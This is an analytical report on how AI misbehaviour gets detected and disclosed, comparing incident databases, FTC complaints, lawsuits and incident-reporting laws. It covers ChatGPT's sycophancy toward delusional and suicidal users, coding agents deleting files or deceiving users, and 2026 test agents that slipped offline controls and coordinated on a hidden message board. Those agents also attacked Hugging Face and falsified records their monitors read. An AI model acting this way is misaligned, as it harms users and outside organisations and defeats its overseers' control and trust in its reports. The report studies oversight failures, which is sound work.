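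Posts on X have their own reporting bias. The people who write them are often programmers, who can recognize odd behavior in a coding agent and know that others will be interested. Employees bound by confidentiality can't post their transcripts, and people who believe a deceptive answer don't post about it because they don't know they were deceived.

Counting incidents by a stricter standard gives a much smaller number. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR scored each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this, and found elements of both in 25. The Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by August, according to Eastern Eye. In one, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym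 class so that its user could have the place.

### Was any database first to show a pattern?

There is no known case in which AIID, AIM or the MIT tracker was the first to show a pattern of misaligned behavior. AIM can't include a failure until a news outlet has covered it, and AIID seldom includes one earlier. Either could still reveal a pattern by connecting stories that reporters had treated separately, as the Wisconsin trooper did with five complaints about Cobalts. The trends the MIT tracker has shown so far, such as the growing share of fraud, mostly concern misuse.

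AIM's labels would make such a connection difficult. In November 2026 AIM recorded that Claude had deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found several agents that deleted files without permission the previous winter. But none of the labels displayed shows whether a model went beyond its instructions. The Claude entry has the same labels for harm to property, content generation and "robustness & digital security" as an entry about a man who used ChatGPT to forge a takeover bid.

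The transcript collection has a better claim to be first, but the claim is limited because laboratory experiments had already produced many of the same behaviors in 2024 and 2025, and individual users had complained about them publicly. The study showed that the behaviors were occurring across many products in ordinary use, before any known lawsuit over agents that disobeyed their users. AIID added the Yue case in May at the earliest, and probably in June, since the case has a higher number than an event from June 4.

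However, the researchers scored the October posts with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, at least three months after the posts appeared. The study therefore does not show that anyone could have warned of the problem in the autumn.

| Date | Agents that disobey or deceive their users |
|---|---|
| First known event | No later than October 2025, when the transcript collection begins |
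| Enough reports held | Between November 2025, when X already carried posts about 65 incidents, and March 2026, when the researchers had scored them |
| The body acts | March 2026, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the pattern |
| First lawsuit | None known over an agent that disobeyed its own user |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | None known |

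## Chatbots, delusions and suicide: complaints, company data and lawsuits compared

The agents in the transcripts posted on X acted against their users' wishes, but chatbots can also do harm by agreeing with their users too readily. In 2025 people began to describe long conversations in which ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, and several families blamed it for a relative's suicide. Within about a year, evidence of these harms reached the press, the courts, OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, so we can compare how quickly each revealed a tendency in the same product.

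### The first lawsuit over a chatbot user's death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the case. In a petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they describe it as the first US wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company.

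The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. As with GM's settlements, outsiders may never see the company's documents.

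Garcia's suit alerted other lawyers and parents to the danger. But it concerned one death and a different company's chatbot, so it could not show how ChatGPT behaved.

### How approval can train a model to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users, even when they are wrong or in danger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it responded by celebrating the hunger.

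A developer can train this habit into a model unintentionally. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and users often like answers that agree with them.

Suppose that a user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful. The numbers below are invented, and w is the weight that the developer gives to approval:

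score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval.

| | Cautious answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| User approval | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score if w = 20% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Score if w = 60% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Training favors the cautious answer until the weight w passes about 55%, and the flattering one after that. The developer may have raised w only to make the model more pleasant to use.

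### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case at the company. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

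This was a systemic alignment failure by the definition used here. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, the fault came from training, and everyone who used the updated model was exposed to it.

OpenAI had some warning, because some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Its automated tests of behavior had good results, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on that result and later called this the wrong decision.

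The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so a flattering model was likely to do well. OpenAI could have found the fault by comparing how often each version endorsed false or dangerous statements.

Within days of the release, users were complaining in public, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from their feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement.

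No reporting body or lawsuit could easily have beaten that. But the change was unusually easy to notice, because anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare the two versions. Users can't make that comparison when a model has been somewhat sycophantic all along. OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Because the company restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, withdrawing the update removed the increase in sycophancy but may not have removed the tendency that was already there.

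### What the FTC had on file

The FTC stores complaints from the public in Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share. The news site Gizmodo filed a public records request for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and published the results in mid-August 2025 in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The 93 complaints included some about canceling subscriptions or fake ChatGPT websites, and one about feeding advice that had made a puppy sick.

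Gizmodo printed eight of the more disturbing ones:

| Date (2025) | Place | What the complaint alleged |
|---|---|---|
| February | Not listed | ChatGPT "admitted" that it was dangerous and programmed to deceive |
| March | Utah | It advised a woman's son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication, and told him his parents were dangerous |
| April | Pennsylvania | It falsely told a sick user that it had called in human help and saved the user's writing |
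| April | Washington | It assured a user over 71 exchanges that the user was not hallucinating, then took this back |
| April | Virginia | It told a user in their sixties about assassination threats and murder investigations as if they were real |
| June | Florida | It imitated therapy and spiritual guidance until the user felt manipulated |
| July | Louisiana | It kept a user in a state of delusion for weeks |
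| July | North Carolina | It stole a user's inventions and "soulprint" |

At least four of these complaints are about conversations before the April 24 update. The Pennsylvania user gave the dates April 3 to 5, and the Washington user gave April 11. If the complaints are accurate, ChatGPT was already reinforcing some people's false beliefs before OpenAI made it more sycophantic. But Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints, because the FTC had removed names and other details.

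By the end of April the agency held three complaints about delusions or a loss of contact with reality, from Utah, Washington and Virginia. Three is also the minimum in the usual alarm rules for drugs. Suppose that one in 1,000 complaints about other products mentioned such a thing, which is an invented and probably generous figure. Even if all 93 ChatGPT complaints had arrived by then, the proportional reporting ratio would have been

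(3/93) / (1/1,000) ≈ 32,

far above the usual threshold of 2. A drug regulator's screening software would have flagged it.

This calculation relies on hindsight because it groups three complaints that are worded quite differently. One describes a delusional breakdown, another "derealization" and the third a "divine war". To connect them, the FTC would have needed a category for chatbots that reinforce false beliefs, and few people had reason to create one in April 2025.

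Complaints about delusions are also hard to believe, because the symptoms that might point to a fault in the model make the person reporting them less credible. An official who read about the stolen soulprint could reasonably have concluded that the writer was unwell and moved on. Drug regulators have this problem less often because a doctor can report a patient's hallucinations. The Utah mother similarly complained on her son's behalf, and her complaint is the easiest of the eight to take at face value.

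Gizmodo's reporters are the first people known to have looked at these complaints as a group. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that a later records request turned up about 200 complaints about AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to decide where to direct its investigators. She did not say whether the agency was using any of the complaints to investigate an AI service.

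The later complaints include some from people who missed GPT-4o. After OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, one user reported uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat, and another complained that GPT-5 had less empathy. Users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain until the flattery stops. A database that coded all the complaints as "emotional harm" would group those from people who thought ChatGPT had manipulated them with those from people who wanted the old model back.

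Complaints were also few relative to the number of users. OpenAI had about 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to the petition in San Francisco. Complaints on all subjects came to one a year for every 730,000 of those users.

### Press reports, the Raine suit and the FTC's first inquiry

In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that accounts of people losing touch with reality after intense chatbot use had gone viral in the preceding weeks under the label "AI psychosis". Friends, relatives and journalists had documented some of the cases, which typically involved delusions of grandeur or paranoia after lengthy conversations. Users and the press therefore publicized the delusions before the first known lawsuits about them, which came in November.

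Suicide became a public issue through a lawsuit. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. He had died on April 11, about two weeks before the sycophantic update. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If so, the company had a record of the danger while he was alive, although no person appears to have acted on it.

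The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The admission applied to the model in general, which one family could not have shown from one chat history.

None of the eight complaints that Gizmodo printed describes a suicide. The dead cannot complain, and their relatives may not know about the conversations until they look through a phone. Those relatives have much more to gain from hiring a lawyer than from writing to an agency that may never reply. Lawsuits are therefore well suited to revealing this kind of harm, but only after someone has died.

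On September 11, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers. In the complaints Gizmodo printed, everyone whose age the FTC listed was at least 30. The inquiry therefore looks more like a response to publicity about teenagers than to the complaints already in Consumer Sentinel, although the agency may have had other, unpublished reasons.

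### OpenAI counts users in distress

OpenAI published its own figures on October 27, 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes the company. Signs of suicidal planning or self-harm appeared among about 0.15% of weekly users, and signs of emotional dependence among another 0.15%. The Decoder applied these shares to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users:

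| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI cautioned that the figures are rough and that the groups overlap. Still, no outside body could have produced the figures, because only OpenAI could search the conversations.

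If American users resemble the rest, the estimates imply that about 47,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. If ChatGPT made matters worse for only one in 100 of those people, that would be about 470 cases a week. Gizmodo's selection from a whole year of FTC complaints contains fewer than ten.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a new version of its default model. The company reported that this version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behavior OpenAI wanted. It also added deliberately difficult tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be delusional.

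The company published these figures two months after the Raines sued and six months after the sycophantic update. It may have had similar figures earlier. An outside body that received such counts every month could have watched for changes without relying on complaints.

### What later lawsuits added

In November 2025 the lawyers who brought the Garcia case helped file seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of users and their families. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe the suits as product liability actions over psychological harm. Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, so they are not neutral. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation, four of the suits involved suicides.

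By then the lawyers had collected accounts from people in several places, noticed that they were alike and linked them to a product, which is much of what a reporting body is supposed to do. In their petition to coordinate the cases, they argued that the plaintiffs had used the same version of the same ChatGPT product. They blamed specific features, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" and a memory that stored intimate details. Unlike the FTC, the lawyers were looking for a common cause, because they needed one to argue that the cases belonged together.

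The court agreed to coordinate 12 cases in February 2026. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* describes them as arising from GPT-4o. The Raines had opposed coordination. Sharing discovery should save time later, but coordination slowed the cases at first because the order barred discovery motions until a judge took charge of the whole group. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

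By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits. One of the newest comes from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to the complaint, as summarized in Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death and helped the boy schedule posts to appear after he died. The conversations took place months after OpenAI announced its improvements. This is consistent with the company's figures, because a model that fails 80% less often will still fail some people when hundreds of millions use it.

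The growth from 12 suits to 33 is also a poor measure of how the harm has changed. Other families learned from news of the first suits that they could sue, much as television coverage prompted patients in New Zealand to report symptoms from their thyroid tablets.

Chat logs are the most valuable evidence from the lawsuits. A complaint to the FTC is one person's recollection of a conversation, while a log shows what the model wrote and what the user had told it beforehand. Courts can also obtain logs quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A year earlier, the complainant in Virginia had asked the FTC to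 investigate their own logs, and nothing indicates that it did.

Internal documents, such as what OpenAI's testers wrote about sycophancy before each release, could show more. Plaintiffs cannot demand these until discovery, so a new complaint relies mostly on chat histories, public statements and former employees. OpenAI's own account of the April update, published before any of these suits were filed, remains the best public evidence of how the fault arose.

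In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, filing suits similar to Florida's from June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that unsafe products were safe, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent discoveries. California sued separately in November over OpenAI's agents.

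Much of what these suits contain is still allegation:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | OpenAI admitted it within days |
| Some testers had doubts before the release | OpenAI admitted it |
| ChatGPT reinforced plaintiffs' delusions or suicidal thoughts | Alleged, often with quotations from chat logs |
| ChatGPT caused users' deaths | Alleged; OpenAI denies it in the Raine case |
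| OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent | Alleged |
| ChatGPT is a product, so strict product liability applies | Disputed; OpenAI argues that it is a service |

Judges have allowed some of these claims to proceed without deciding whether they are true. For example, OpenAI failed to stop a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT did this or whether it led to the killing.

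### The FTC's subpoenas

In 2026 the FTC turned to AI companies again, this time to investigate possible violations of consumer protection law. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on September 30 in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On October 14 the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make top executives testify.

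These demands could produce evidence about sycophancy, since they cover what OpenAI promised its customers, but the behavior of AI agents reportedly prompted them. By then the complaint from Utah was 19 months old, and the FTC is not known to have acted on it or similar complaints.

### Were the users already ill?

ChatGPT has so many users that many of them have psychosis or think about suicide. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resembled the general population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times as many as OpenAI estimated had possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's estimate therefore cannot show that ChatGPT makes anyone ill, because it would be much the same if the chatbot had no effect. Similarly, heart attacks among Vioxx users were not enough by themselves to show that the drug caused them.

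OpenAI makes a similar argument about individuals. In its response to the Raines, it said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he first used it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Some plaintiffs say they were already ill before the alleged harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions.

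In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, state attorneys general list incidents including poisonings, hospitalizations for psychosis and "delusional spirals", and write that sycophantic outputs have also harmed people with no prior vulnerabilities. This is hard to verify from press reports, because a journalist may not know a person's medical history, and someone who has never had a psychotic episode may still have been vulnerable to one.

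Whether ChatGPT caused an illness is a separate question from whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. If it told a man with bipolar disorder that his delusions were true, it failed, even if he would have become just as ill without it. A chat log can establish that kind of failure, which is often enough to detect misalignment. But one log cannot show how common the failure is, and plaintiffs' lawyers naturally quote the worst passages. Estimating its frequency would require a random sample of conversations with people in distress, which only OpenAI can draw.

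To find out whether sycophancy makes people worse, a researcher could use the April 2025 update as an accidental experiment. For about four days, ChatGPT was more sycophantic than it had been before or would be afterwards. If 0.07% of 500 million weekly users normally showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 350,000 people, with a random variation of about

√350,000 ≈ 590.

A 1% rise would add 3,500 people, about six times that. Weekly counts also vary for other reasons, such as holidays and news events, so OpenAI would need data from several weeks before and after the episode. Four days may be too short for a delusion to develop, and people might voice strange ideas more freely to a model that agrees with them. Even so, this comparison would be better evidence of cause than another hundred complaints. OpenAI's account of the episode does not include such a comparison.

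### The five dates for sycophancy, delusions and suicide

OpenAI and its users revealed the sudden change in April 2025, and the press revealed the delusions. The lawsuits over suicide came before any reporting body acted publicly.

| Date | The April 2025 update | ChatGPT and delusions | ChatGPT and suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | April 24, 2025 | No later than March 2025, in the complaint from Utah | No later than April 2025, when Adam Raine died (alleged) |
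| Enough reports held | By April 27, in OpenAI's user feedback | Between April and July 2025, in the FTC's files | Not established for the FTC; OpenAI could search its own logs |
| The body acts | No outside body acted; OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 | No FTC action known on these complaints | September 2025, with the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots |
| First lawsuit | None known before the withdrawal | November 2025 | August 2025; Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024 |
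| Pattern public through a lawsuit | Users and OpenAI had already made it public | November 2025; the press had reported it by August | August 2025, when the Raines sued and OpenAI admitted a general weakness; four more suits over suicides followed in November |

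## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the reporting laws that mostly missed them

ChatGPT's users could see that it flattered them, and some complained, but no outsider could watch the 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. California and the European Union already had laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but it was doubtful whether those laws covered the break-ins.

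### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training new research models. OpenAI intended many of the agents to work alone and offline, but on May 12 an agent left a note for others on a shared internal server, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet.

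A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. But the people who led the response to the next warning did not realize that agents were using the server as a message board. By July 4 the agents had overloaded the server and caused an outage. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and were online again.

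In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and on July 11 hundreds of them went to Hugging Face looking for help with the test. They reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

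Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew at that point that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its network on July 19 and its staff connected this to Hugging Face on July 20. The company disclosed this publicly on July 21.

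The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In both accounts, Hugging Face was the first to recognize an attack, and it needed OpenAI's help to find out whose agents had carried it out.

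### What the independent investigation added

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

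The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to work out the hidden answers, but they expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If OpenAI had filled in a reporting form on July 21, it would probably have given the wrong motive.

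The break-in fits the definition of a systemic alignment failure. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, and it traced their behavior partly to training. It found in its training records that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had reinforced some of the cheating.

This does not show that OpenAI could have measured the trend in May, because it had since used hindsight to improve its monitoring software. The 700 attackers also should not be counted as 700 separate failures. Many of them joined after reading other agents' messages, so their decisions were not independent in the way that RotaShield's cases in different families were.

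### Who noticed the other break-ins, and whom they told

In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

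Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

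Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI dates its own alert to July 19 | The public on July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
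| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Australia's government in September, a month after OpenAI found out |
| Claude models break into outside systems | Not established for each case | The public, between July 30 and September 9 |
| Claude model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic, in late September | The police in early October |
| Gemini hacks three companies | Not established | The public, after nearly two months |
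| Meta model hacks a company | Not established | The public, in August |

None of these incidents is known to have become public because a government office received a report and published it. The delays had different causes. Anthropic took about two months to notice the Philadelphia tip and then told the police quickly, so a stricter deadline would have made little difference. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the breach and waited.

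### Did one disclosure lead to others?

OpenAI's July 21 statement showed other developers what kind of failure to look for in their own records. Anthropic began disclosing its cases nine days later. Four nonprofit groups write in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that, after the Hugging Face attack, news reports described AI companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events.

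The order of the announcements is weaker evidence than it looks. Google apparently knew about Gemini's break-ins for weeks before it mentioned them, so a reporter's question, rather than a new search, may have prompted its announcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published about a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR had also published a report documenting dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Some of the pattern was therefore on record independently of the searches that followed.

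Still, the episode suggests that pooled information has a use besides counting. Developers could use a good description of one agent's behavior to search their own logs, which nobody else can see, much as the Wisconsin trooper learned from one wreck which words to search for. A reporting body could send out the description the day it received it, without naming the company involved.

OpenAI was left to decide when to release the details, and they came slowly. Three days after the company's first statement, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (interviewed in Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, 36 days after it first acknowledged its role.

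A wave of reports after publicity would normally suggest stimulated reporting, as with the thyroid tablets in New Zealand. This is less of a worry with AI agents, because a developer with intact logs can usually check whether an agent entered somebody else's computer, whereas a doctor often can't tell whether a tablet caused a headache.

Similar incidents may have different causes. OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them offline, while Claude was online because of a mistake in the set-up. Both then carried on attacking real systems, which may be a tendency they share. A developer who fixed one cause might wrongly assume the other was fixed too.

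### California's four triggers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

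| What must have happened | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No injury known |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Far below the law's scale for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
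| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no injury is known |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguable |

California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

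The first three triggers require an injury or a disaster. The fourth comes closest to applying. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the scoring software would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, during a test of hacking rather than deception. It would be much harder to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the trigger also requires.

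New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met that definition. No federal law clearly requires companies to report a break-in either.

These thresholds resemble NHTSA's rule for self-driving cars, which covers crashes but not a car running a red light without hitting anything. Such thresholds hinder early detection because an agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody shows the same tendency as one that escapes and does serious damage.

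### Did the EU's reporting duty apply?

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track "serious incidents" and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

Part of the disagreement is over whether the attack caused the kind of harm the Act covers. Fischer and Presta point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

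Fischer and Presta support their doubts with a link to a Lawfare article by Herbosch and Bastians (2026). But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable. Fischer and Presta worry that the next incident may not be.

Commentators also disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this a structural gap. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, so the reporting duty may not have applied to it. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) takes the opposite view and warns companies not to assume that the law exempts models they keep in-house.

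Even if the Act did not cover the main attacking model because it was unreleased, it might have covered another model involved. OpenAI acknowledges that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI described Sol separately from the "pre-release" model, so Sol was apparently not just a research prototype.

OpenAI reported the attack anyway, so nobody had to settle the question. The uncertainty mattered more in the "RubyGems" security incident, named after a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it, and added that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also notes that the law does not make fully clear how serious an incident must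 be to require a report.

The AI Office could demand information without waiting for a report, a power that most of the reporting bodies described so far lacked or seldom used. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. By August 29 it had sent its first requests to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu. The first request concerned "systemic risk", and Huxiu links it to that summer's break-ins.

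Fischer and Presta report that the Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the Office has also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during cybersecurity tests. On November 24, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the latest developments. The Office is not known to have published any answers, so the public has not yet learned anything about the agents from its requests.

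### Would a stricter deadline have given a warning?

Reporting deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI had at least three candidates for that day. Suppose that a law had covered all three, and that the team's discovery in late May happened on May 31:

| What OpenAI discovered | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving messages and going online, May 31 | June 3 | June 15 |
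| The server outage, July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| The link to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

The attack began on July 11. If the clock had started in May, either deadline would have produced a report about four weeks or more before the attack. If it had started on July 5, only the 72-hour deadline would have produced a report before the attack, three days ahead. If only the attack itself had started the clock, both deadlines would have fallen after OpenAI's public statement, so the reporting duty would not have sped up disclosure.

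A reporting law's scope therefore matters more here than its deadline. A law limited to serious harm would not have required reports of the two earlier discoveries, which were the useful ones. But OpenAI's security leaders had not understood the messages when they rebuilt the server, so a report from them on July 8 would probably have described an outage and some stolen credentials. An official reading it would have had even less reason than they did to expect an attack on another company.

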